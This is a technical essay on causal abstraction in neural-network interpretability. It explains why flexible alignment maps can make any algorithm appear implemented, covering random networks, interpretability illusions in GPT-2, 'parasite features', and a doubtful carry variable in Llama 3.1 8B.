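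The rotation does differ from the circuit's translation in being linear, which means that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old activations. No weighted sum of *D*₁ and *D*₂ can give *B*₂, because *B*₂ is 1 only when they are equal. Changing one of them from 0 to 1 lowers *B*₂ if the other is 0 and raises it if the other is 1, whereas a weighted sum changes in the same direction either way. Including the inputs in the sum doesn't help. If we allow only linear translations, the circuit no longer counts as implementing the stepwise algorithm, and a translation can't carry out the comparisons that the algorithm is supposed to make.

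Most researchers who look for variables in networks already work within this limit. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode the variables they use in directions or flat subspaces of activation space. The psychologist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1986 that neural networks represent concepts this way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders and rotation-based searches both produce features of this kind, whose values come from projecting the activations onto a line. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and syntax that assume the hypothesis.

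One reason to use linear maps is that a layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can read off a variable that lies along a direction in one step. The network could therefore easily use a variable that a linear map can recover. Linear maps have also been useful for prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which a model says whether a price lies between two numbers. Locating the algorithm's variables with linear maps helped predict whether the model would still be right when the price was in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

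But the hypothesis is a claim about what training tends to produce, and some networks are exceptions. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction identified the symbol and whose length gave its position in the sequence, with very different scales for different positions. Two occurrences of the same symbol therefore lay along the same line. A rotation can't separate them into different coordinates, so a search limited to rotations would miss variables that these networks use. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, although some features of those models need more than one dimension. Neuroscientists, who often use linear maps to match brain recordings to computational models, disagree about whether such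 maps are too restrictive or still too permissive.

Even a search limited to linear translations has plenty of room to fit accidents of the examples, because a rotation of 768 activations, the width of BERT's layers, has 294,528 adjustable numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore want to know whether an alignment still works on inputs unlike those used to find it. They expect the right class of translations to vary with the kind of system and the task. The causal test takes that class as given, so establishing the right one for a particular network would require studying how that network learns and generalises.

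## Untrained language models that pass the causal test

The causal test stops excluding algorithms if researchers may translate a network's layers in any invertible way. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it. They also trained flexible alignment maps on language models with random weights and got perfect IIA for the name-order algorithm.

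The theorem allows each layer its own alignment map, which can transform that layer's activations in any invertible way. No map applies to the input or the output, so the network's answer is still the one it ranks highest. Interventions can use only values that the network produces on some input, perhaps after an earlier intervention. Within these limits, there are always maps under which every intervention on the network has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts.

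This mapping covers every input and every swap, whereas Putnam's covered a single run of a rock that took no input. It also doesn't relabel the outputs. It meets much of Chalmers's requirement, since each variable has its own coordinate and every combination of values leads to the right result. It lacks only a separate physical region for each variable, which causal abstraction doesn't require.

### The five assumptions

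The network has to solve the task, because its answers must match the algorithm's when nobody intervenes. No map can correct wrong answers, since applying a map and then its inverse leaves a layer's activations unchanged.

The network must also be large enough for the algorithm. Each variable needs its own activation, and every layer needs at least one spare activation. The activations must be ordered so that each variable comes after the variables it depends on.

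The theorem requires the possible inputs to be countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Texts are countable because each is a finite string from a finite vocabulary. Digital images are countable too. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the equality networks, because their inputs are lists of arbitrary real numbers, which aren't countable.

Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. A layer that turns negative numbers into zeros can violate this condition, but Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the design behind most language models, almost surely meets it when its weights are random. Two given inputs could produce the same activations only if some random weight took one exact value, which has probability zero when the weight is drawn from a continuous range. Since there are only countably many pairs of inputs,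 the probability that at least one pair produces the same activations is also zero. The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers of unlimited precision, which a computer can only approximate.

Finally, for every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the activations must make the network rank that answer strictly first. Some language models have too little capacity to produce every word in their vocabulary, but in practice models seem able to produce nearly all words.

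### A map for four prompts

The proof constructs the map directly, as a small example shows. Suppose a network handles only four prompts about Mary and John, such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". One of its layers has two activations. The rest of the network uses only the first activation, and outputs "Mary" if it is positive and "John" if it is negative.

| Prompt | Names in order | Giver | Answer | Activations | New coordinates |
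|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary, John | Mary | John | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | Mary, John | John | Mary | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | John, Mary | John | Mary | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | John, Mary | Mary | John | (−1, 4) | (4, 4) |

The network's answer is already determined by this layer, and no later computation depends on whether the giver's name came first or second. We still want a map under which the layer holds that variable.

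We start by giving each prompt two new coordinates, either of which identifies it on its own. The simplest choice is to write the prompt's number twice. We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable, with 1 and 3 standing for "giver first" and 2 and 4 for "giver second", and keep the second coordinate as a spare.

We take prompt 1 as the base and prompt 2 as the source. The interchange intervention copies the source's first coordinate into the base, which gives (2, 1). No prompt produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. According to the algorithm, the answer should be the name that comes first in the base, Mary. We therefore pick activations that make the network answer "Mary" and that we haven't used elsewhere, such as (1, 21).

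We do the same for every other combination. The diagonal of the next table holds the network's real activations, and we made up the other twelve entries.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | (−1, 1) | (1, 21) | (−1, 31) | (1, 41) |
| Base 2 | (−1, 12) | (1, 2) | (−1, 32) | (1, 42) |
| Base 3 | (1, 13) | (−1, 23) | (1, 3) | (−1, 43) |
| Base 4 | (1, 14) | (−1, 24) | (1, 34) | (−1, 4) |

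After each swap, we look up the new pair of coordinates in the table, put the corresponding activations into the network, and let it continue. Its answer matches the algorithm's in all sixteen cases, so IIA is 100%. No two entries are the same, so the map is invertible on these points. It can leave all other points fixed, except for a few that have to move to make room.

The same network can implement a different algorithm just as perfectly, such as one that identifies the giver and outputs the other name. With prompt 1 as the base and prompt 3 as the source, this algorithm predicts "Mary", whereas the name-order algorithm predicts "John". To show that the network implements the new algorithm, we only have to reverse the sign of the first activation in eight of the twelve made-up entries.

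We filled in those entries by running the algorithm ourselves on every combination of prompts. The network only checked the sign of one number. Aaronson's waterfall objection applies here because whoever wrote the labels had already done the calculation.

### The general proof

A language model has infinitely many possible prompts, so we need to know that the map will never run out of unused activations. If some setting of the activations makes the network rank "Mary" strictly first, all close enough settings do too, because the network's output varies continuously. These settings form a region with uncountably many points. There are only countably many prompts and swaps that we can build from them, so the region always contains settings that the map hasn't used.

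An algorithm may also have variables in several layers, so Sutter and colleagues work through the layers in order from the input. For each layer, they prove that the assigned coordinates determine the values of the algorithm's variables in that layer, that the rest of the network turns the current activations into the algorithm's answer, and that the spare coordinates still record the values of all earlier variables.

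If an intervention at layer 3 puts the network into a made-up state, the activations at layer 4 still carry information about the intervention, because different states at layer 3 lead to different states at layer 4. The map for layer 4 can therefore convert those activations into the values that the algorithm would compute next. Each layer thus serves as an input memory like the one Chalmers added to his clock and dial, except that it also records interventions.

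The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but gives no reason to think anyone could find it. The map may send neighbouring activations to distant points, and building it requires complete information about the network's behaviour. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. They ran their experiments to test whether a map trained on a limited number of examples could do the same.

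### Equality networks

Sutter and colleagues used three kinds of map in their experiments. The first leaves the activations unchanged, so the variables have to be found in individual neurons. The second is the linear map used in distributed alignment search, which is essentially a rotation. The third is a reversible neural network, which is nonlinear. It splits the activations into two halves, runs one half through a small network, and adds the result to the other half. It then repeats this with the halves swapped. We can undo each step by recomputing the added numbers and subtracting them. Adding steps or widening the small networks makes the map more flexible.

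They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With linear maps, IIA again fell sharply between the first layer and the third. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. A researcher using rotations would conclude that the network makes the comparisons early and then merges them, but the flexible map provides no evidence for this. Zaghw and colleagues observe that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in a network a variable is represented.

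The most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. The earlier finding that rotations can't raise IIA in small random networks therefore doesn't extend to nonlinear maps.

The theorem doesn't cover these random networks, because it assumes a network that solves the task. But a network that fails the task can still score well, as the four prompts show. Suppose the network answered "John" to every prompt. The diagonal entries for prompts 2 and 3 would be wrong, and no map could correct them. We could still choose the twelve made-up entries so that they give the right answers, as long as some activations make the network answer "Mary". IIA mostly measures runs in which the base and the source differ, so the network's ordinary mistakes hardly affect it.

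In a more revealing experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs matches too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers yes if either result is positive. The other checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and answers yes if both results are positive. The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the other algorithm's variables there.

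With linear maps, the algorithm trained into each network got a perfect IIA in that layer, while the wrong algorithm got about 0.75 in one network and about 0.65 in the other. With nonlinear maps, the wrong algorithm did as well as the right one, or almost as well. Both networks were right more than 99.9% of the time, so their accuracy could not have shown which algorithm each used. Linear maps had an advantage here because the training had put the variables into separate groups of neurons, which nobody has done in an ordinary network.

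### Pythia models on the name-picking task

Sutter and colleagues then tested four Pythia language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The prompts resembled "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for which the right answer is Juana. The map could use half of the middle layer's coordinates to hold the name-order algorithm's only variable.

Only the two larger models learn this task, but with nonlinear maps, randomly initialized versions of all four models reached an IIA of 100%. The fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their randomly initialized versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of such small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes it harder for a map to extract the necessary information.

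The 410M model begins to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage tested, including before training. A four-layer map did almost as well, with a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting common words largely regardless of context. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

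The maps themselves needed a lot of training. Each was trained for two passes over a million interventions, and many had a low IIA for a long time before it suddenly jumped. For the random 31M model, the error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Someone who had stopped training at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm didn't fit.

### Alignments that the maps could not learn

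For the equality algorithm that stores only the first object, IIA stayed at around 50% in the fully trained networks with every kind of map. By the theorem's reasoning, a suitable map should exist if the activations still identify the first object.

Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had lost that information. They ran 1,280,000 inputs through it, repeated the test ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. But training had pushed the activations of some inputs very close together. The smallest distance between two inputs that agree on both comparisons fell from 0.085 at the input to 0.00033 in the third layer. For inputs that differ in at least one comparison, it fell only from 0.16 to 0.015. The network had nearly erased the differences that don't affect its answer, so a map would need extremely fine adjustments to recover them.

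The map could make those adjustments for a small number of examples. When the researchers trained it on only 1,000 interventions, it reached an IIA of over 0.99 on them. When they trained it on 1,280,000, it could not get above 0.55 even on its training examples. They conclude that the reversible network was probably too small. If so, the algorithm failed the flexible test only because the map had limited capacity, and it might have passed with a larger map.

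Sutter and colleagues repeated the name-picking experiment on five versions of the 410M model that started from different random weights. One fully trained version had learned the task, but they could not align it with the algorithm even with a nonlinear map. They suspect the map's training went wrong, since they lacked the computing power to try many settings. A low score may therefore mean that the algorithm doesn't fit the model, that the map is too small, or that the map's training failed.

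### Accuracy against complexity

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss variables that a network stores in some other form, as the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues do, but those who allow any map can make every algorithm fit. Between these extremes, a more complex map generally gives a higher IIA, and there is no agreed rule for weighing the score against the map's complexity.

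The same difficulty arose with probes, and researchers have tried to reuse some of the remedies. In 2024, Arora and colleagues applied Hewitt and Liang's control for memorisation to causal methods. Comparisons with random networks are still useful if we hold the map's complexity fixed. A one-layer map fits the trained 410M model but not the random one, so training must have made the variable easier to reach. An eight-layer map fits both, so its perfect score on the trained model is not evidence of anything the model learned.

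One argument for preferring linear maps is that their scores rise as the model learns the task. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but admit that they can't state it formally. It is close to circular, since it uses linear maps to support the hypothesis that justifies using linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task. And if IIA merely followed accuracy, we would learn little from it that we couldn't learn from the model's answers. The networks with a built-in algorithm are better evidence for linear maps, because there the scores differed between two algorithms that give the same answers.

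Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. If there is reason to think that a network encodes the relevant variables linearly, they advise allowing only linear maps. Otherwise, they expect that researchers will have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Unfamiliar names

In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new to the map but reused names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the training and test sentences shared no names. On the random 410M model, even complex maps now failed. On the fully trained model, a nonlinear map still had a perfect IIA, and a linear map did reasonably well.

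The map for the random model had probably learned how particular names appear in its activations, like our table for Mary and John, which has no entries for Juana and Kristi. The trained model presumably handles different names in similar ways, so a map that works for some names also works for others. In this case, requiring the map to generalise distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

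The requirement doesn't always work so well. In the equality experiments, each object was a list of random numbers, so nearly all the test objects were new. The maps still scored over 80% on random networks, and they also matched trained networks to an algorithm those networks weren't trained to use. New inputs can expose a contrived map only if they differ from the old ones in a way that affects the map. The experiment with unfamiliar names also tested only one algorithm, so we don't know whether a flexible map for a rival algorithm would have transferred to the new names too.

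### Cheap implementation and good explanation

Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, but they don't think it refutes their definition of implementation. They start from the interventionist view of causal explanation, on which we explain something by finding out what would make a difference to it and how we could, in principle, control it. A contrived map fully meets that standard because it lets us set any of the algorithm's variables without disturbing the others, and the network then behaves exactly as the algorithm predicts. People who want to exclude such maps could require natural groupings, or an independent theory of what the states represent, but they would have to justify these requirements on grounds other than control.

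Geiger and colleagues also point out that people usually welcome similar theorems. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results let us infer something about an agent's inner structure from its success alone, and they don't restrict the mapping either. One could likewise read the proof by Sutter and colleagues as a recipe for controlling a network through any algorithm we like.

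The four prompts suggest that this control may have little value. Anyone who can set the first activation to a positive number can already make the network answer "Mary", and the map adds only instructions, taken from the algorithm, about when to do so. Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the maps are to find when they write that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but reversible networks did learn the maps for the name-order algorithm and for both comparisons in the equality task.

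Their more important claim is that a network can truly implement an algorithm that explains little about the network. They think control would be nearly all we could ask of an explanation if we cared only about one network, at one moment, on a fixed set of inputs. But researchers observe only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs, and they may also want to predict how further training will change it. The task itself usually has no precise boundary either. For example, nobody can list every case that counts as summarising a text.

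They illustrate the point with a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the members of each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work for arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that the child's procedure is less general than we thought. Similarly, a network that has the general procedure must set its variable for "same" correctly when given a new kind of object, without help from the experimenter. Geiger and colleagues expect this only if the variable corresponds to something the network itself uses.

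A good explanation in this sense need not have the highest IIA. Suppose a network compares objects correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly. The ordinary algorithm would not, but it is simpler and may lead to better predictions. It also lets us say that the network mistook one object for the other, whereas under the algorithm with the exception, the network made no mistake.

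Geiger and colleagues' main evidence is a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which the variables located in a model helped predict its success with prices in other currencies. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they processed the new input with an algorithm they already used. The study used only linear maps, so it is evidence that linear maps can support predictions, but not that flexible maps can't. Testing that would require fitting both kinds of map to the same prompts and comparing how well they predict the model's mistakes on new prompts. The study also didn't examine further training, for which the proposal still needs evidence.

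### Restrictions in later work

Some researchers still use flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition to locate variables in language models. Two methods extended distributed alignment search with nonlinear maps, and the competition judged them by IIA. Given the theorem, a higher IIA from a more flexible map is not enough to show that it has located a variable more accurately.

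Other work limits the mapping from the start. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) cites the result on random networks as a reason to distrust high IIA from very expressive maps. Its method replaces parts of a network with simpler mechanisms from a restricted set. Researchers can write out the resulting smaller causal model in full, and they then check it with interchange interventions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, so they can't amplify a faint signal.

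*Position* (2026) asks researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. For causal abstraction, one listed assumption is that the match between the network and the algorithm holds under interventions. With an unrestricted map, a match that meets this condition always exists, so researchers would also have to disclose which maps they allowed and why. Allowing only linear maps would still need a justification, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can pass the causal test by connecting directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation.

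## A carry digit found in Llama that the model may not use

A linear alignment map can't compare two values or look up answers in a table, but it can still mislead researchers. Changing an input property in the new coordinates may change the output just as the algorithm predicts, even though only the map links that property to the output.

### Two directions that do nothing separately

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that returns its input, a number *x*, unchanged. Of its three hidden activations, *h*₁ and *h*₃ both equal *x*, and *h*₂ is always 0. The output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so *x* reaches the output through *h*₃. *h*₁ tracks the input but has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ would have an effect only if it changed, which it never does.

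Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we intervene only on *h*₁ and *h*₂. The pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) is (1, 0) in the base and (5, 0) in the source, so copying *h*₂ replaces 0 with 0. The output stays at 1 whether we copy *h*₁, *h*₂ or both from the source.

Now we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, so the new coordinates are its sum and its difference, up to a constant factor. The base has a sum of 1 and a difference of 1, and the source has a sum of 5. If we copy the sum from the source and keep the base's difference, then *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 5 and *h*₁ − *h*₂ = 1, so *h*₁ = 3 and *h*₂ = 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the sum carried the input to the output. This works for every pair of inputs, so the sum has an IIA of 100%. The intervention succeeds because it turns the variation in *h*₁ into a change in *h*₂.

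Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using distributed alignment search to find a single direction for the order of the names in the name-picking task. They searched the MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons that works alongside the attention heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. It has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 weighted sums of them, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions don't change its output. Makelov and colleagues also searched the layer's residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

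The researchers copied each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make the model predict the wrong name. They measured the percentage drop in the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model tends to predict the wrong name. They also repeated each swap after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later components. For the residual stream, they removed only the part that doesn't affect the heads that copy the name.

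| What the researchers copied | Fall in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the preference for the right answer, although copying the whole MLP slightly strengthens that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappears without its ignored part, even though that part can have no effect alone. In the residual stream, the direction's effect hardly depends on its ignored part. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in it with an even stronger effect, so the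 effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

They found a similar pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, where copying one direction could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". They also showed that this kind of copying is closely related to a method of editing facts by changing a model's weights, which would explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

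### Whether a faithful direction can include an ignored part

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these cases illusions. Inputs usually vary a network's activations partly along directions that later layers ignore, so they expect a variable that the network really uses to vary along those directions too. (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, signed the reply and also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).)

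They show this with the same tiny network. Its output, 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, stays the same when *h*₃ rises by 2 and *h*₂ falls by 1. Even the direction of *h*₃ alone, (0, 0, 1), lies partly along the direction of that change. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, copying along *h*₃ gives 5, but copying along the remainder gives only 1.8. The test would therefore reject *h*₃, the one activation that plainly carries the signal.

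The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales it to length 1, which would make the drop larger. Rescaling actually gives an output of 5, so *h*₃ passes. But the sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂ also passes the rescaled test, because the output depends on only one direction in this network. The test therefore rejects the good direction without rescaling and accepts the bad one with it, which supports the reply's general point.

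Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because a suitable rotation of all three activations gives the sum the role that *h*₃ has now. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result would mislead anyone. They repeated the search and got an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they would read the lower score as a failure to find anything. A measure of the fall in preference can give a large value even when the answer stays the same. If the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure reports a fall of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to an answer, so three components with effects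 of this size could together change the answer.

The objection is stronger against the factual experiment. The researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, such as those about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The result therefore matches the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and a direction fitted to one pair probably wouldn't work for other facts.

On this evidence, the MLP in GPT-2 small would not have misled a researcher who required a high IIA. The problem is more serious if a misleading linear map can also score well on new inputs.

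### Making a subject's gender control the verb

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues deliberately construct maps of this kind. They look for two directions in a layer. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, for example by whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Moving the activations along a steering direction changes the output, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. If a map links two such directions that operate independently in the model, they call the result a parasite feature.

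A model can use both directions. An English model uses the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are". Wu and colleagues' defence of directions the model ignores therefore doesn't apply here. The objection is that the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

Suppose one coordinate of a layer gives the subject's gender and another gives its number. The model gives a plural verb higher probability when the number coordinate is above 1, and a singular verb higher probability when it is below −1. We keep the gender coordinate but replace the number coordinate with number minus three times gender. This map is linear and invertible.

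| Sentence | Gender | Number | Number − 3 × gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −3 | −6 |
| The first sentence with gender copied from the second | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The interchange intervention copies gender and keeps the last column at 0. Converting back to the original coordinates adds three times the new gender to that 0, which sets grammatical number to 3. The model now prefers "are", although both sentences had singular subjects. The plural came entirely from the map's multiplier.

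Any multiplier works if it is large enough that a swap between the two groups crosses the threshold and small enough that a swap within a group has no effect. Suppose the gender coordinate varies from 1 to 1.2 for women and from −1 to −1.2 for men. A swap between groups changes gender by at least 2 and must raise number by more than 4, so the multiplier must be above 2. A swap within a group changes gender by at most 0.2 and must move number by less than 2, so the multiplier must be below 10.

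Sutter and colleagues prove a general theorem with three conditions. The layer must have a steering direction and a discriminative direction, and there must be room for a suitable multiplier. Let *d* be the least distance of either group from the midpoint between them, *s* the largest spread within a group, and *t* the steering threshold. Let *m* be the largest distance of any input from the midpoint of the steering direction, and *g* the smallest distance of any input from a threshold. The third condition is

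*g* / *s* > (*m* + *t*) / 2*d*

and the two directions must not lie along the same line. In the example, 2/0.2 = 10 is greater than (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If the conditions hold, some invertible linear map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, whether or not the network connects the two directions.

The proof also requires the model to give the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes, because a swap within a group only preserves the existing answer. An ordinary English model doesn't follow "the woman" with "are", so it doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions for this algorithm. In the experiment, the researchers asked for no change after a swap within a group.

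Unlike the map in the table, a rotation can't multiply a difference. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations. It requires the groups to be further apart, with *d* greater than *m* + *t*, and limits how much each group may vary along both directions. Our example doesn't meet the distance requirement, because *d* is 1 and *m* + *t* is 4. Restricting maps to rotations therefore makes parasite features harder to find but doesn't exclude them.

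### Tests on Pythia and other models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all of a layer's activations, then applies a linear map to the first two coordinates only. The intervention copies the first coordinate.

They first tested Pythia-1B on sentences like the ones above. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. In layer 4, the best layer, copying the coordinate for the subject's gender strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. A plain rotation also had some effect, but less consistently.

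The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5B, where, at the best layer, the more flexible map changed the odds of the intended verb form by a factor of about 17 and a rotation changed them by a factor of about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both changed the odds by a factor of about 12. Sutter and colleagues don't claim to know why, but rotations may find parasite features in this model.

They also used Llama 3.1 8B to judge the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." The model should base its judgment on the adjectives. They trained a map to make the noun control the answer instead, with entertainment nouns counting as positive and food nouns as negative. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training, swaps between the two kinds of noun made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. So a contrived map can generalise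 to new words. Unlike the map that failed on unfamiliar names, this one uses a general distinction between food and entertainment that the model represents.

Nobody would seriously propose that English verbs agree with gender. A parasite feature is more likely to mislead researchers when it resembles a variable they have good reason to expect.

### The carry variable in Llama

To add 27 and 64 on paper, we add 7 and 4, write down 1, and carry 1 into the tens column. A benchmark for interpretability methods proposed that language models similarly use a variable that records whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. If they do, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 (the base) with its value from 18 + 11 (the source), which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

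Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but earlier researchers had failed to find the carry variable with rotations. Sutter and colleagues trained their more flexible map on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It worked well, and best in layer 20. A researcher who looked only at intervention accuracy could reasonably have concluded that Llama stored the carry variable in a way that kept rotations from finding it.

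Sutter and colleagues then kept the distinction between sums with and without a carry, but trained new maps to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. The maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every amount. Under one of them, copying a carry into a sum raises the answer by 7. No sensible method of addition has such a variable, and the model's normal answers would be wrong if it used one.

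This control greatly weakens the evidence for the carry variable, because the same procedure would have succeeded for variables that the model surely doesn't have. But it doesn't prove that the map for ten is parasitic too, because Llama could use a carry variable that happens to support other maps, or store one in a nonlinear form that this method can't find.

### Removing the carry directions

If the model uses the two coordinates that the map found, removing them should make its arithmetic less accurate. Sutter and colleagues removed them from layer 20 and ran the rest of the model. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten control trials, removing random pairs of directions from the same layer gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points.

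The model can therefore add almost perfectly without these directions. But it might still use them when they are present, because language models can compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. If Llama held the carry in two places and either was enough, removing one would hardly affect its accuracy, even if the model normally used both. Sutter and colleagues accept this limitation and treat the result as strong evidence rather than proof.

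The error rate rose from 0.9% to 1.2%, and the resulting accuracy of 98.8% is below the average of the random trials by more than those trials typically varied. The directions may therefore contribute slightly to addition, but far less than one would expect of the model's only carry variable. Sutter and colleagues couldn't run the same test on the gender map because Pythia doesn't perform that task.

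### A map of where the outputs change

Sutter and colleagues also laid out a grid of points in the plane of the two coordinates, moved a randomly chosen test prompt to each point, and recorded how the output changed.

In both the gender map and the carry map, the two groups of prompts were separated along one diagonal, inside a region where the output didn't change. Moving along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first, changed the output. For addition, the output rose by ten on one side of the region and fell by ten on the other.

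For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary agreement, where the subject's number should control the verb's number. The map worked best in layer 2, where singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs. A single direction could both separate the prompts and steer the output.

The earlier example shows the difference. Copying both gender and number from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man gives (1, −3), and the verb stays singular. It becomes plural only if we copy one of the map's coordinates and keep the other. Similarly, in the tiny network, copying both *h*₁ and *h*₂ had no effect, but copying their sum did. With a genuine number variable, moving a singular sentence all the way to the position of a plural one changes the verb.

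The positions of the prompts are better evidence than the right angle, because a linear map can stretch one coordinate more than another and so change angles. A right angle also doesn't prove that two directions are unrelated in the model, since a later layer could combine them. The researchers concede that it is hard to define what it means for two directions to operate independently in a deep network. They regard either of two signs as generally sufficient but not necessary. One is that the properties are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are. The other is that moving along one direction doesn't shift the output boundary of the other. The first sign doesn't help with addition, because a carry should change the tens digit.

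### States that no input produces

Interventions often put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* explains why with a simple example. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that copying coordinates can produce such states for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. It also found unnatural states when using three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

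Unnatural states can be harmless, for instance if they differ from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. They are a problem if they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that ordinary inputs of the relevant kind do not activate. The paper gives an example with three units that add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and those of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to two inputs of class B makes both count as class A. One gets its positive score from the first unit, as a natural input might, but the other gets it only from the third, which no natural input activates. The right output is therefore misleading evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

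As a partial remedy, the researchers trained alignment maps with an extra penalty for swapped states far from the average of natural states with the same values of the algorithm's variables. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the states more natural without lowering IIA. In artificial tasks, it also helped the maps work on new classes. But the researchers warn that hidden pathways could still become active even when swapped states are closer to natural ones.

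Intervening on a parasite feature can also produce a natural state. In the gender example, the intervention moved the state to (1, 3), where we would expect a sentence about "the women next to the counter" to lie. The model may often be in that state, but not when the input is about one man.

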